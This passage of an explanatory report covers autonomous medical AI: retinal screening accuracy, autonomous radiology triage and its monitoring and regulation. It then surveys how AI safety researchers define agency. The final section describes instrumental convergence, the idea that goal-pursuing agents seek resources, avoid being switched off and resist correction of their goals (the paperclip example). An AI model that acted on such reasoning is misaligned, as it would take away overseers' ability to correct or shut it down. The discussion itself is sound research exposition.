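Changing the camera can reduce accuracy. Digital Diagnostics has its own handheld version, LumineticsGo, which takes one picture per eye with lower contrast and less of the retina in view, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues put its sensitivity at 81% and its specificity at 82%, though they are describing a competitor's product.

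A fair comparison requires running several programs on the same photographs. Grzybowski and Brona (2021), in *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms*, found only two published comparisons of this kind before their own, and their own sample was deliberately unrepresentative. Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, ran 21 algorithms on handheld-camera pictures of 312 eyes from 156 patients. A study of this size can identify a poor algorithm but would probably be too small to show which of the good ones is better.

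### Evidence from use

The strongest results from working clinics concern whether patients get examined at all. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the ACCESS trial, in which young people with diabetes either had an autonomous AI exam during their diabetes visit or received a referral and education about eye exams. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a review, reports that 100% of the first group completed an exam, compared with 22% of the second. The 100% follows largely from the design, because patients had the exam while they were already in the clinic. The trial also went beyond the US labels of IDx-DR and EyeArt, which cover only adults.

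The same review reports that 64% of patients with an abnormal AI result went on to see an eye care provider, compared with 22% of the control group. These percentages probably describe different kinds of patient. The control group had no AI result to follow up, so its 22% seems to be the same people who completed an exam in the first comparison. The patients with an abnormal AI result had just heard that something was wrong with their eyes, which is a strong reason to keep an appointment.

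A trial in Rwanda better isolates the effect of speed. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that AI screening of 827 patients identified 275 who needed a referral. Researchers randomly assigned these patients to hear the result immediately or to wait for human grading. Referral attendance was 51.5% in the first group and 39.6% in the second (p = 0.048, barely significant). The AI had flagged everyone in both groups for referral, so accuracy can't explain the difference. The likely reason is that the first group heard the result before leaving, which a program can arrange more easily than a remote specialist with a backlog.

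*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* reports that autonomous screening let specialists in Bangladesh get through more work. The trial randomised groups of patients rather than individuals. It included only three specialists from one health system, and its findings apply to clinics with a permanent queue and no appointment slots, where any time a specialist saves on one patient goes to the next. A clinic with gaps in its schedule would gain less.

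Studies of accuracy from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. In September 2025, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* described a program that screened 343 people in India. For disease serious enough to refer, its sensitivity was 78.9% and its specificity 98.1%. For retinopathy of any severity, the paper reports a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7%. This can't be right, because the program found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the human graders found it in 189, which limits its sensitivity to about 66%. The counts fit if the two figures were swapped. If so, the program missed about a third of the affected eyes and raised almost no false alarms.

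*Accuracy of portable artificial intelligence-supported fundus camera*, published in May 2026, reports the opposite pattern. Among 126 primary care patients, the software identified all 17 who needed a referral, but its specificity was 57.8%, and only 27% of its positive results were correct. With only 17 such patients, its true sensitivity could still be about 80%. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (November 2025) found that EyeArt also leaned towards caution, tending to rate disease as more severe than ophthalmologists did. The paper defends this as a safety-oriented design, which is reasonable where specialists have time for the extra referrals.

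A September 2026 study from Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, tested an offline program on general outpatients and found referable retinopathy in people who did not know they had diabetes. The finding is useful for those patients, but the label for IDx-DR rules out using it to look for diabetes.

Autonomous screening is still rare in the United States. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues put it at under 0.1% of diabetic eye screenings, even though reimbursement is available. They attribute the low use to older devices' long imaging sessions and frequent need for eye drops, problems that their own product addresses.

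### How these devices fail

Ungradable photographs are the most visible failure, and they don't occur at random. In the IDx-DR trial, 48% of the participants without an analysable result had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the rest. Ten of the 33 people whose photographs the program rejected had more than mild retinopathy. Including those ten, 208 participants were known to have the disease, and the program flagged 83% of them. Referring everyone without a result, as the label instructs, would raise that to 88%.

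A program can also accept photographs that it should reject. In the Indian study, human graders judged 50 eyes ungradable, many because of cataracts. The program rejected only four eyes in total, so it gave results for at least 46 eyes whose photographs people considered unreadable. A high gradability rate can therefore mean that the software handles poor images well or that its quality check is too lenient.

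Macular oedema is especially hard to detect in flat photographs because it thickens the retina, and a single picture doesn't show depth. A reader or program has to infer it from other signs, such as fatty deposits. The Indian program found only 9 of 34 affected eyes. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19 patients whose OCT scans showed oedema at the centre of the retina, while human readers found only six from the patients' photographs. However, IDx-DR may have flagged some of those 16 because of other lesions, since it gives one result for all diabetic eye disease.

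A negative result also doesn't rule out other eye diseases. Eleven trial participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the program did not flag six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of those six had some form of glaucoma. The program also did not flag 13 of the 26 people with signs that can indicate macular degeneration, an age-related loss of central vision. It was working as intended in all these cases, but a patient who gets a negative result could easily conclude that their eyes are healthy and skip the full examination that might find glaucoma.

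Finally, many patients don't act on a correct referral. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review of six studies, includes an American cohort in which only 99 of 279 patients in the AI group (35.5%) followed up within three months. That was still a higher rate than in the comparison group, where 14 of 117 (12%) did, but patients weren't randomly assigned to the groups.

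In the example of 1,000 patients, IDx-DR correctly refers 87 people with disease. At the ACCESS trial's follow-up rate, 31 of them would never see an eye care provider, and at the Rwandan rate 42 wouldn't, even with an immediate result. Both numbers are more than twice the 13 patients with disease whom the program misses. A practice that wants to find the people who didn't follow up has to call them itself. At their next screening, the program will analyse four new photographs, with no information about whether they kept the eye appointment.

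## How can software report normal X-rays and mammograms with no radiologist?

IDx-DR gives a result for every patient whose photographs are good enough. Radiology software permitted to work without a human reader issues the final report only on the images it scores as most clearly normal, and sends the rest to a radiologist. Vara, a Berlin company with such a product for mammograms, calls this arrangement autonomous triage.

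Hospitals are interested because they have too few radiologists and many normal images. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, put the UK's shortage of radiologists at 30% and estimate that 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and Vara says around 97% of screening mammograms are normal.

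### How the software chooses its cases

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a CE mark for chest X-rays in March 2022. *Autonomous Radiology AI*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, quotes ChestLink's intended use, which allows two outcomes. If the software confidently rules out "actionable radiological findings", it reports the X-ray as normal directly to the doctor who ordered it. Otherwise, the X-ray goes to a radiologist as usual.

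The confidence comes from a classifier's score and a very cautious threshold for calling an image normal. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* shows how this can work with another company's product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, which scores each X-ray from 0 to 100 for ten abnormalities. The researchers measured "normality" by subtracting the highest of the ten scores from 100. Suppose an X-ray's highest score is 7, for a nodule. Its normality is 93, so if the threshold is 95, a radiologist will read it, even though the score indicates that a nodule is unlikely.

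A threshold this strict sends many healthy patients' images to the radiologist. Nash and colleagues report that software tuned for autonomous use has sensitivities above 99% but specificities of 28% to 67%. A retinal screener with a specificity of 28% would be useless, because it would refer 72 of every 100 healthy patients to an eye doctor. In autonomous triage, a radiologist reads those 72 images, as they would have without the software. A less strict threshold saves radiologists more work but misses more disease. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* describes a different chest X-ray product that correctly cleared 346 of 458 normal films but also cleared 2 of 64 abnormal ones.

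A missed abnormality is the critical error because nobody is due to look at the image again, and the referring doctor, who receives a normal report, may stop investigating. A five-hospital NHS trial suggests how long the delay could be, although its software only moved suspicious X-rays up the radiologists' queue. According to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, patients with lung cancer waited a median of about 45 days from X-ray to diagnosis, and 177 days when both the software and the radiologist had missed the cancer at first.

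Oxipit advertised ChestLink's certificate as the first for a "fully autonomous AI". Hardian Health prefers the term "partial autonomy", which is more accurate because ChestLink can issue a final report when a chest X-ray is normal but not when it shows pneumonia. The AMA's levels of autonomy don't reflect this limit because they don't depend on the share of patients the software covers.

### How ChestLink performed

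AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported that Louis Plesner and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Without seeing the software's results, two chest radiologists decided which X-rays were normal, and a third settled disagreements. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a larger UK study that compared the software's results with 82,761 existing clinical reports.

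| | Copenhagen | UK |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays or reports | 1,529 | 82,761 |
| Normal according to clinicians | 429 | 37,048 |
| Normal X-rays that ChestLink cleared | 120 (28%) | 9,821 (26.5%) |
| The same, as a share of all examinations | 7.8% | 11.9% |
| Abnormal X-rays that ChestLink cleared | About 10 | 426 |

The Copenhagen figure of about 10 follows from the study's sensitivity of 99.1% on 1,100 abnormal X-rays. If every UK report that wasn't normal was abnormal, the UK results imply the same sensitivity, to one decimal place.

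The share of the software's normal reports that are wrong depends on how many patients have something abnormal, as well as on its sensitivity. In Copenhagen, ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99%, but about 8% of the roughly 130 X-rays it cleared were abnormal, because 72% of the patients had an abnormal X-ray. In a group of 1,000 patients where 80% are normal, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 224 correct normal reports and about two wrong ones, an error rate below 1%. Autonomous triage therefore suits outpatient clinics and screening programmes better than hospital wards, and ChestLink cleared a larger share of the Copenhagen outpatients (11.6%) than of the patients overall.

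Most of the errors seem to have been minor. Plesner said his team "could not find a single chest x-ray" on which the software had made a major mistake. The UK researchers judged 15 of their 426 disagreements clinically significant, about 0.15% of the X-rays cleared. They used a language-processing program to sort the existing reports into normal and abnormal, so some of the disagreements may be due to mistakes by that program or the original clinicians. The NHS takes more than 8 million chest X-rays a year. At the UK study's rate, using ChestLink on all of them would produce around 1,450 clinically significant disagreements annually. Radiologists also miss things, and the study doesn't show whether they would miss more than the software on the same X-rays.

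Oxipit's own claims are more favourable. According to The Verge's *First autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*, the company said that ChestLink made zero "clinically relevant" errors in its pilot programmes. This could well be true and still be of little use to a hospital, because at the UK error rate, a pilot that cleared 500 X-rays would have nearly an even chance of producing no significant errors. Oxipit also says ChestLink can automate up to 40% of normal X-rays, while the two studies found 28% and 26.5%. "Up to" makes the claim hard to refute, but a hospital planning its staffing should use the lower figures.

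In both studies, clinicians also reported the X-rays, so no patient's care depended on ChestLink alone. Plesner's team recommended larger prospective studies in which radiologists would still review the X-rays that the software reported. The company advises hospitals to first audit past X-rays, then run the software under supervision before letting it report alone. It also says that customers can sign the reports themselves or review a quality dashboard, and that those outside the UK already do. Its customer numbers therefore wouldn't show how many patients receive a report that no person has checked.

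The NHS trial, which covered 93,326 chest X-rays and 558 patients with lung cancer, gives reason to be careful about promises of faster care. Median time to diagnosis was 44 days when the software set the reading order and 46 days when it didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The median wait for a CT scan was the same in both groups. Software that reports normal X-rays by itself could save radiologists more time than software that only sets the reading order, but patients with suspected cancer would still wait for a CT scan.

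### Vara's certificate for mammograms

On 2 September 2026, Vara announced a CE certificate that lets its software report screening mammograms as normal with no radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist reads each of the remaining mammograms. The certificate covers only organised population screening, so it excludes women who come to a clinic with a lump or other symptoms (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*).

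Vara's product and Oxipit's ChestLink are both in Class IIb. Hardian Health, which had not seen Oxipit's technical file, guessed that the company had avoided the higher Class III by arguing that a missed finding could cause serious deterioration but not death. Hardian Health found this argument reasonable, since an X-ray that can wait three months in a backlog is unlikely to show anything critical. The argument is weaker for mammograms, because screening is meant to find a deadly disease while doctors can still treat it.

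Vara attributes the certificate largely to ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), a second system that supervises the first. According to Vara's press release, ATMON sets and monitors the operating point at each site. It tracks changes in the mammography machines, the health of the system and daily signs of performance. If any of these moves outside defined limits, it returns the site to full radiologist reading. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, says it also tracks the site's cancer detection rate and the rate at which it recalls women for further tests.

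These descriptions come from the company, and neither the press release nor Muff's longer post gives the limits or says how often ATMON has sent a site back to full reading. The press release says that more than 50% of Germany's screening programme runs on Vara, while Muff's post says more than 60%. Muff writes that, even with the certificate, screening programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow".

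### What the PRAIM study tested

Vara calls PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, an important part of the evidence for its certificate. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. MedTech Dive reports that Vara funded the study, and the second author, Stefan Bunk, is Vara's co-founder and chief technology officer.

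In PRAIM, two radiologists still read every mammogram independently, and they chose case by case whether to use Vara's viewer. The viewer tagged examinations as "normal" if the software rated them highly unsuspicious. It also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists when they had just cleared an examination the software rated highly suspicious. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. When at least one radiologist used the viewer, the pair found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did. Recall rates were about the same.

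The software tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal, covering 262,055 women. Radiologists found cancer in 45 of them, or about one in 5,800. If nobody had read the tagged mammograms, all 45 would have received a normal result.

Eisemann and colleagues estimated the effect of autonomy after the study, in a "fictitious scenario". They recalculated the results as if every examination tagged as normal had been reported as normal without a radiologist reading it. Cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher in the study itself, and recalls fell by 15%. But the extra cancers came mainly from the safety net, whose alerts led radiologists to 204 diagnoses. A programme can have that benefit while its radiologists still read every examination. Autonomy itself reduces recalls and reading, but it also misses a small number of cancers.

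The scenario's 56.7% cut in workload refers to the number of examinations. Skipping the tagged examinations would save less reading time, about 46%, because radiologists using the viewer already spent an average of 39 seconds on them, compared with 67 on the others.

The true number of missed cancers could be higher than 45, because that count includes only those a radiologist caught. A cancer that the software and both radiologists missed would appear later, either between screenings, as an "interval cancer", or at the next screening. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look for these cancers after two to three years of follow-up.

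The tag may also have made the radiologists less careful. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged examinations in the AI group, compared with 2.3 in the control group, where nobody saw the tag. The comparison rests on only 45 cancers, and the radiologists determined which group each examination went into, so assignment wasn't random. Still, the difference is consistent with automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer. Eisemann and colleagues suggest this bias may have helped to prevent false recalls. If radiologists defer to the tag, keeping them in the process protects patients less than patients might assume, so removing them would also take away less protection.

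The radiologists' freedom to choose also left more of the cancers in the control group, because some of them read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to other software for the rest. The researchers therefore had to replace their planned analysis with one that gave most weight to comparable cases. Their checks support the result, but random assignment would have avoided the problem.

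MASAI, a randomized Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, tested a more modest way to save work. The software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists, so a person still read every one. Ya Libnan's *AI helped doctors find 29% more breast cancers* (2026) reports that readings fell by 44.2%. The AI-supported group also had no more interval cancers than the trial's margin allowed. Hospitals can therefore get much of the saving while radiologists still read every mammogram, and the evidence for this approach is better than the evidence so far for autonomous triage.

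### Performance drift

A threshold that is safe when a hospital installs the software may not stay safe, because the software's accuracy can change over time. This is called performance drift, and it can happen when the patients, the imaging equipment or the diagnostic criteria change, even if the software's weights do not. Suppose a screening site buys a new mammography machine whose images get slightly lower scores. If the threshold stays the same, the software will clear some examinations that it would previously have sent to a radiologist, and a few of those may show cancer.

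*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography software performed well on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services. When it was run live at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care, its input differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. They concluded that safe use requires continuous monitoring.

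Autonomy makes this monitoring harder. Hospitals normally check quality by comparing one reader's reports with another's, but Nash and colleagues point out that this isn't possible when no radiologist reports the image. They suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. This should work reasonably well for chest X-rays, since an audit of 500 would find about 20 disagreements at the UK study's rate. In breast screening, though, a radiologist would have to read about 5,800 cleared mammograms to find one cancer at PRAIM's rate.

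ATMON's signals have a similar limitation. ATMON is probably good at detecting the usual causes of drift, and a new machine or a sudden rise in the share of mammograms cleared would show up within days. It would probably take much longer to detect a rise in missed cancers. The typical PRAIM site screened roughly 2,000 women a month and found about 12 cancers, so a drop of two or three a month could easily be chance.

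The press release says that ATMON provides the "continuous human oversight" that the EU's AI Act will require. But ATMON is software that provides an alarm and a way to hand the work back to people. That counts as human oversight only if someone at the site or the company pays attention to the alarm and the site still has enough radiologists to read everything at short notice. A programme that had cut staff because of autonomous triage might not have enough radiologists to do this.

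### Radiologists' objections

In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America jointly wrote that autonomous AI was not ready for clinical use. According to The Verge, they argued that programs were inconsistent and often did worse on patients outside the settings where they were developed. ChestLink had nearly the same accuracy in Copenhagen and the UK, which partly addresses this concern for that program. The concern remains for particular groups of patients, and Nash and colleagues cite studies that found lower sensitivity in ethnic minorities.

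Another objection is that "normal" has no agreed meaning. An elderly patient with chronic lung disease may have an X-ray that is normal for them but would be worrying in a healthy 25-year-old. An X-ray taken after surgery can look strange but be what the surgeon expected. When writing a report, a radiologist also considers why the doctor asked for the X-ray. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. They propose that professional bodies agree on a definition, that manufacturers disclose theirs, and that doctors be able to ask for a radiologist's review. Such a review would help the smoker only if the doctor knew to ask for it.

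Radiologists also worry that if software takes the easy cases, the remaining ones will be harder and more tiring. A radiologist who rarely sees a normal chest X-ray may become less sure of what one looks like, and trainees need normal images to learn from. Nash and colleagues think hospitals could deal with this by mixing some normal X-rays back into the worklist and by having trainees give second reports on X-rays the software has cleared. Both measures would take up some of the time the software saved.

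Experience with other AI has made radiologists sceptical that the time savings are real. The Royal College of Radiologists, the UK's professional body, reports that using AI had no effect on workload in 56% of radiology departments, and that 37% had more work. Those departments mostly used tools that add to a radiologist's reading. Autonomous triage has a better chance of saving time because it removes some of that reading.

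Responsibility for errors is as unsettled here as it is in retinal screening. Nash and colleagues note that instructions for radiology AI usually make the health professional responsible for every decision, which makes little sense if no professional saw the image. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?* (2026) says delegates at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology heard that a human would remain ultimately responsible for what AI misses. It isn't clear who that human would be for an X-ray that ChestLink has reported as normal.

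### The law in the United Kingdom and the United States

A hospital that uses approved software must also comply with medical radiation law, which in the UK means the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, known as IR(ME)R. *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, official guidance for England from the AI and Digital Regulations Service, says that only qualified and trained human operators can be responsible for the clinical evaluation of an X-ray, and that AI may support their decisions but not replace them. Nash and colleagues, who want the regulations changed, conclude that autonomous reporting is currently illegal in the UK.

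Oxipit suggests the barrier may be "a misunderstanding, or a mirage", since hospitals can decide how to use the software and a person can sign its reports. But if a radiologist has to take responsibility for evaluating each X-ray, ChestLink is no longer reporting autonomously. Similarly, the British company behold.ai says it received clearance in 2020 to diagnose normal chest X-rays with its software, but regulators required a radiologist to evaluate every decision.

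Patients may also have a right to refuse an automated report. The UK has its own version of the GDPR's right concerning automated decisions, and Nash and colleagues think it would apply to a diagnosis. A hospital would then need a separate process for patients who want a radiologist to read their images.

The rules may change. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government has yet to respond. The recommendations include continuous monitoring of AI devices in use, and the commission found that public support for AI depends partly on human oversight, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026). Nearly 700,000 women are due to take part in an NHS trial of AI in breast screening. Most images may need only one specialist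 instead of two, but according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, a specialist will still see every scan.

In the United States, FDA appears not to have authorised any software to report chest X-rays or mammograms without a radiologist. Oxipit told The Verge in 2022 that it planned to apply. According to RT Medical, a company blog and a weak source, no regulator had authorised anything like Vara's product in breast imaging before that product received its European certificate. FDA cleared at least 255 other radiology AI devices in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, and in April 2026 it refused a request to exempt four types of device from 510(k) review. It has also given breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, to two programs that draft chest X-ray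 reports for a radiologist to review (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). The first company to seek permission for autonomous triage would probably have to use the De Novo route, as IDx did for its retinal program, because there is no autonomous radiology product to serve as a predicate.

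## What do AI safety researchers mean by agency?

AI safety researchers use "agency" to mean a feature of the system itself, but they differ over how to recognise it. Some grade systems on several scales, and others have proposed mathematical tests. Vendors use "autonomy" to mean that a human has been taken out of the process, as when a hospital lets ChestLink issue reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

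### Grading agency by degrees

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to draw a line between agents and everything else. They list four characteristics, and a system has more agency the more of them it has, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is how far the system can accomplish a goal without anyone spelling out how.
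- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a human in between.
- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the results, follows up the bibliographies and writes the summary. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest, so the user no longer decides which papers are relevant. WebGPT, an early language model that could browse the web, could do this to some extent.

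Chan and colleagues separate agency from autonomy, which in their scheme corresponds mostly to directness of impact. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues write that such robots "are autonomous but do not have agency". This fits poorly with their scheme, which has no cut-off for agency, because a robot that welds car doors unaided affects the world quite directly and so would seem to have some agency. But the example shows that they don't think running without an operator is enough for agency.

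They chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They don't mean that a system with agency is to blame for the harm it causes. They think people can be held responsible for harm caused by AI agents, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee hurts someone.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and identified four properties, each graded from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction, on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. Goal complexity ranges from a single goal that the system pursues directly, through goals it has to break into many subgoals, to goals it generates itself.

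Efficacy, the remaining property, combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. A simulated environment matters least and the physical world most. A "mediated" environment, where the system affects the world only through what people do with its output, falls in between. A system with few available actions in the physical world and one with a moderate effect through human intermediaries both get a grade of 3.

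Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scales to four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can operate a computer; and Waymo's driverless car.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
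| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo plays at a superhuman level but has the lowest grade in three of the four columns, so agency in this sense is not the same as skill. The grades are judgements, and some are debatable. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a higher grade for goal complexity than AlphaGo, even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it lacks the reasoning to break down very complex requests. They suggest a more concrete measure, the length of the tasks a system can reliably complete, based on how long people take to do them.

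On this account, an entity that pursues no goal isn't an agent, however little supervision it has. Efficacy depends partly on the people around the system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a medical AI that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review with one that gives treatment through connected devices. The same model can gain efficacy when someone gives it new tools or removes an intermediary.

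The Functional Intentionality Test is a newer attempt to turn grades of this kind into a test procedure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, reports that Chiappetta and Mahari derived the test from American case law and philosophical writing about intent. The test examines, among other things, whether a system keeps to a stable goal when someone tries to redirect it, and whether it predicts the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions. A system whose behaviour is "purely reactive" gets the lowest grade for purpose.

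### The adaptation test

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They take the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described agents as systems "moved by reasons". For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that exactly fits a pipe blocks the water well, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

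Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it was heading with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left the rest of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

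and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Now an experimenter changes q to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese starts heading left. It should also head left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that it usually slides the wrong way (p = 0.25), because that has become the best way to end up on the right.

Further experiments can show what the mouse's goal is. In one, the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means of getting the cheese. The experimenter can also stop the mouse's choice from affecting where it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the cheese, it had been responding because of what its choices led to. Kenton and colleagues turned this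 procedure into an algorithm that changes one part of a system at a time, records what else responds, and identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals.

The algorithm provably gives the right answer under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent always makes the best choice available. Few real systems do. The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model of the mouse left out the cheese, the algorithm would label the mouse's position as its goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that essentially the same causal model can be written in two ways, and that the algorithm finds an agent in only one of them. This is a weakness in a method meant to discover agents, but it doesn't undermine the basic idea of checking whether a system adapts.

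Under this test, a machine that people designed or trained may not be an agent on its own. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process counts as an agent because it adapts to what works, but the policy it produces generally does not, because the policy is frozen once training ends. They consider it an important insight that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

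The test's implications are less clear for an agent built on a language model, whose weights are also frozen during a task. Such an agent can read that a command now does something different and change its plan, much as a person would. It passes if reading about the change counts as changing its policy, rather than as one more observation that the same policy takes into account. The first interpretation seems closer to the purpose of the test, since Kenton and colleagues accept that one can inform a human about a change by telling them.

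They also show how the test can expose a hidden goal. Researchers had worried that a system recommending online content might push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. One proposed remedy was to have the system maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But developers usually build such a model from records of past behaviour. If people reacted differently to what they saw, the records would differ, which would change the model and then the recommendations. The system would therefore be adapting to how it influences people, which is what the remedy was supposed to prevent.

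### Comparing a goal with a rule

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a way to judge whether a system is an agent using only a record of what it did. The method compares two explanations of that record. In one, the system is a "device" that follows a rule from inputs to outputs. In the other, it is an agent whose outputs are roughly the best ones for achieving some goal. The better explanation is the one that makes the observed behaviour more probable.

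Let D be the probability of the system's outputs, given its inputs, if it is a device. This is an average over many possible rules. Let G be the same probability if it is an agent, averaged over possible goals, with an allowance for mistakes. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a gridworld, a simple maze of squares. A triangle moves through it in four directions, and four coloured balloons sit at fixed places. A device chooses its next move based on what is in the square ahead and which way it last moved. With six kinds of square and four previous moves, there are 24 situations and more than 100 trillion possible rules for choosing moves. An agent has one of only four possible goals, each of which is to reach a particular balloon.

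The scores in the table are negative logarithms of G and D, so the lower score marks the better explanation.

| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
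| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

For the direct trip to the magenta balloon, the gap of 6.85 means odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow trip to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's behaviour, because a simple rule would have been very unlikely to reach the balloon at all. The triangle that switched balloons counts as an agent only if the calculation allows an agent to change its goal. If the calculation assumes a single fixed goal, the triangle's score as an agent is 92.14, which is worse than its score as a device.

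These results depend on which goals the researchers allowed. One could say that the triangle following the walls "wants to avoid walls", but that wasn't one of the four goals. The method also has no third option, so it classifies the random triangle as a device with 92% probability even though neither explanation fits it well. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and reflects what the observer already knows.

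Their test and the adaptation test can give different answers for the same system. AlphaGo contains a network that chooses strong moves without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing it as a mechanism would take a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts its play well. Kenton and colleagues generally wouldn't count a frozen network like this as an agent unless they included its training. They also object that Orseau's method is based only on what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They argue that the method can't work when a system has very few possible behaviours, such as a single yes-or-no choice, because no goal could be shorter than a description of the behaviour. This objection matters for any program with only two possible results, including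 a screening test.

### Why goal pursuit worries researchers

If a system selects actions for their effect on a goal, people can predict some of those actions without knowing the goal. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, information or computing power, and an agent that has been switched off can't achieve anything. An agent also has a reason to stop people from correcting its goals. For example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would make fewer if people changed its goal to making as few as possible. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same means of achieving them.

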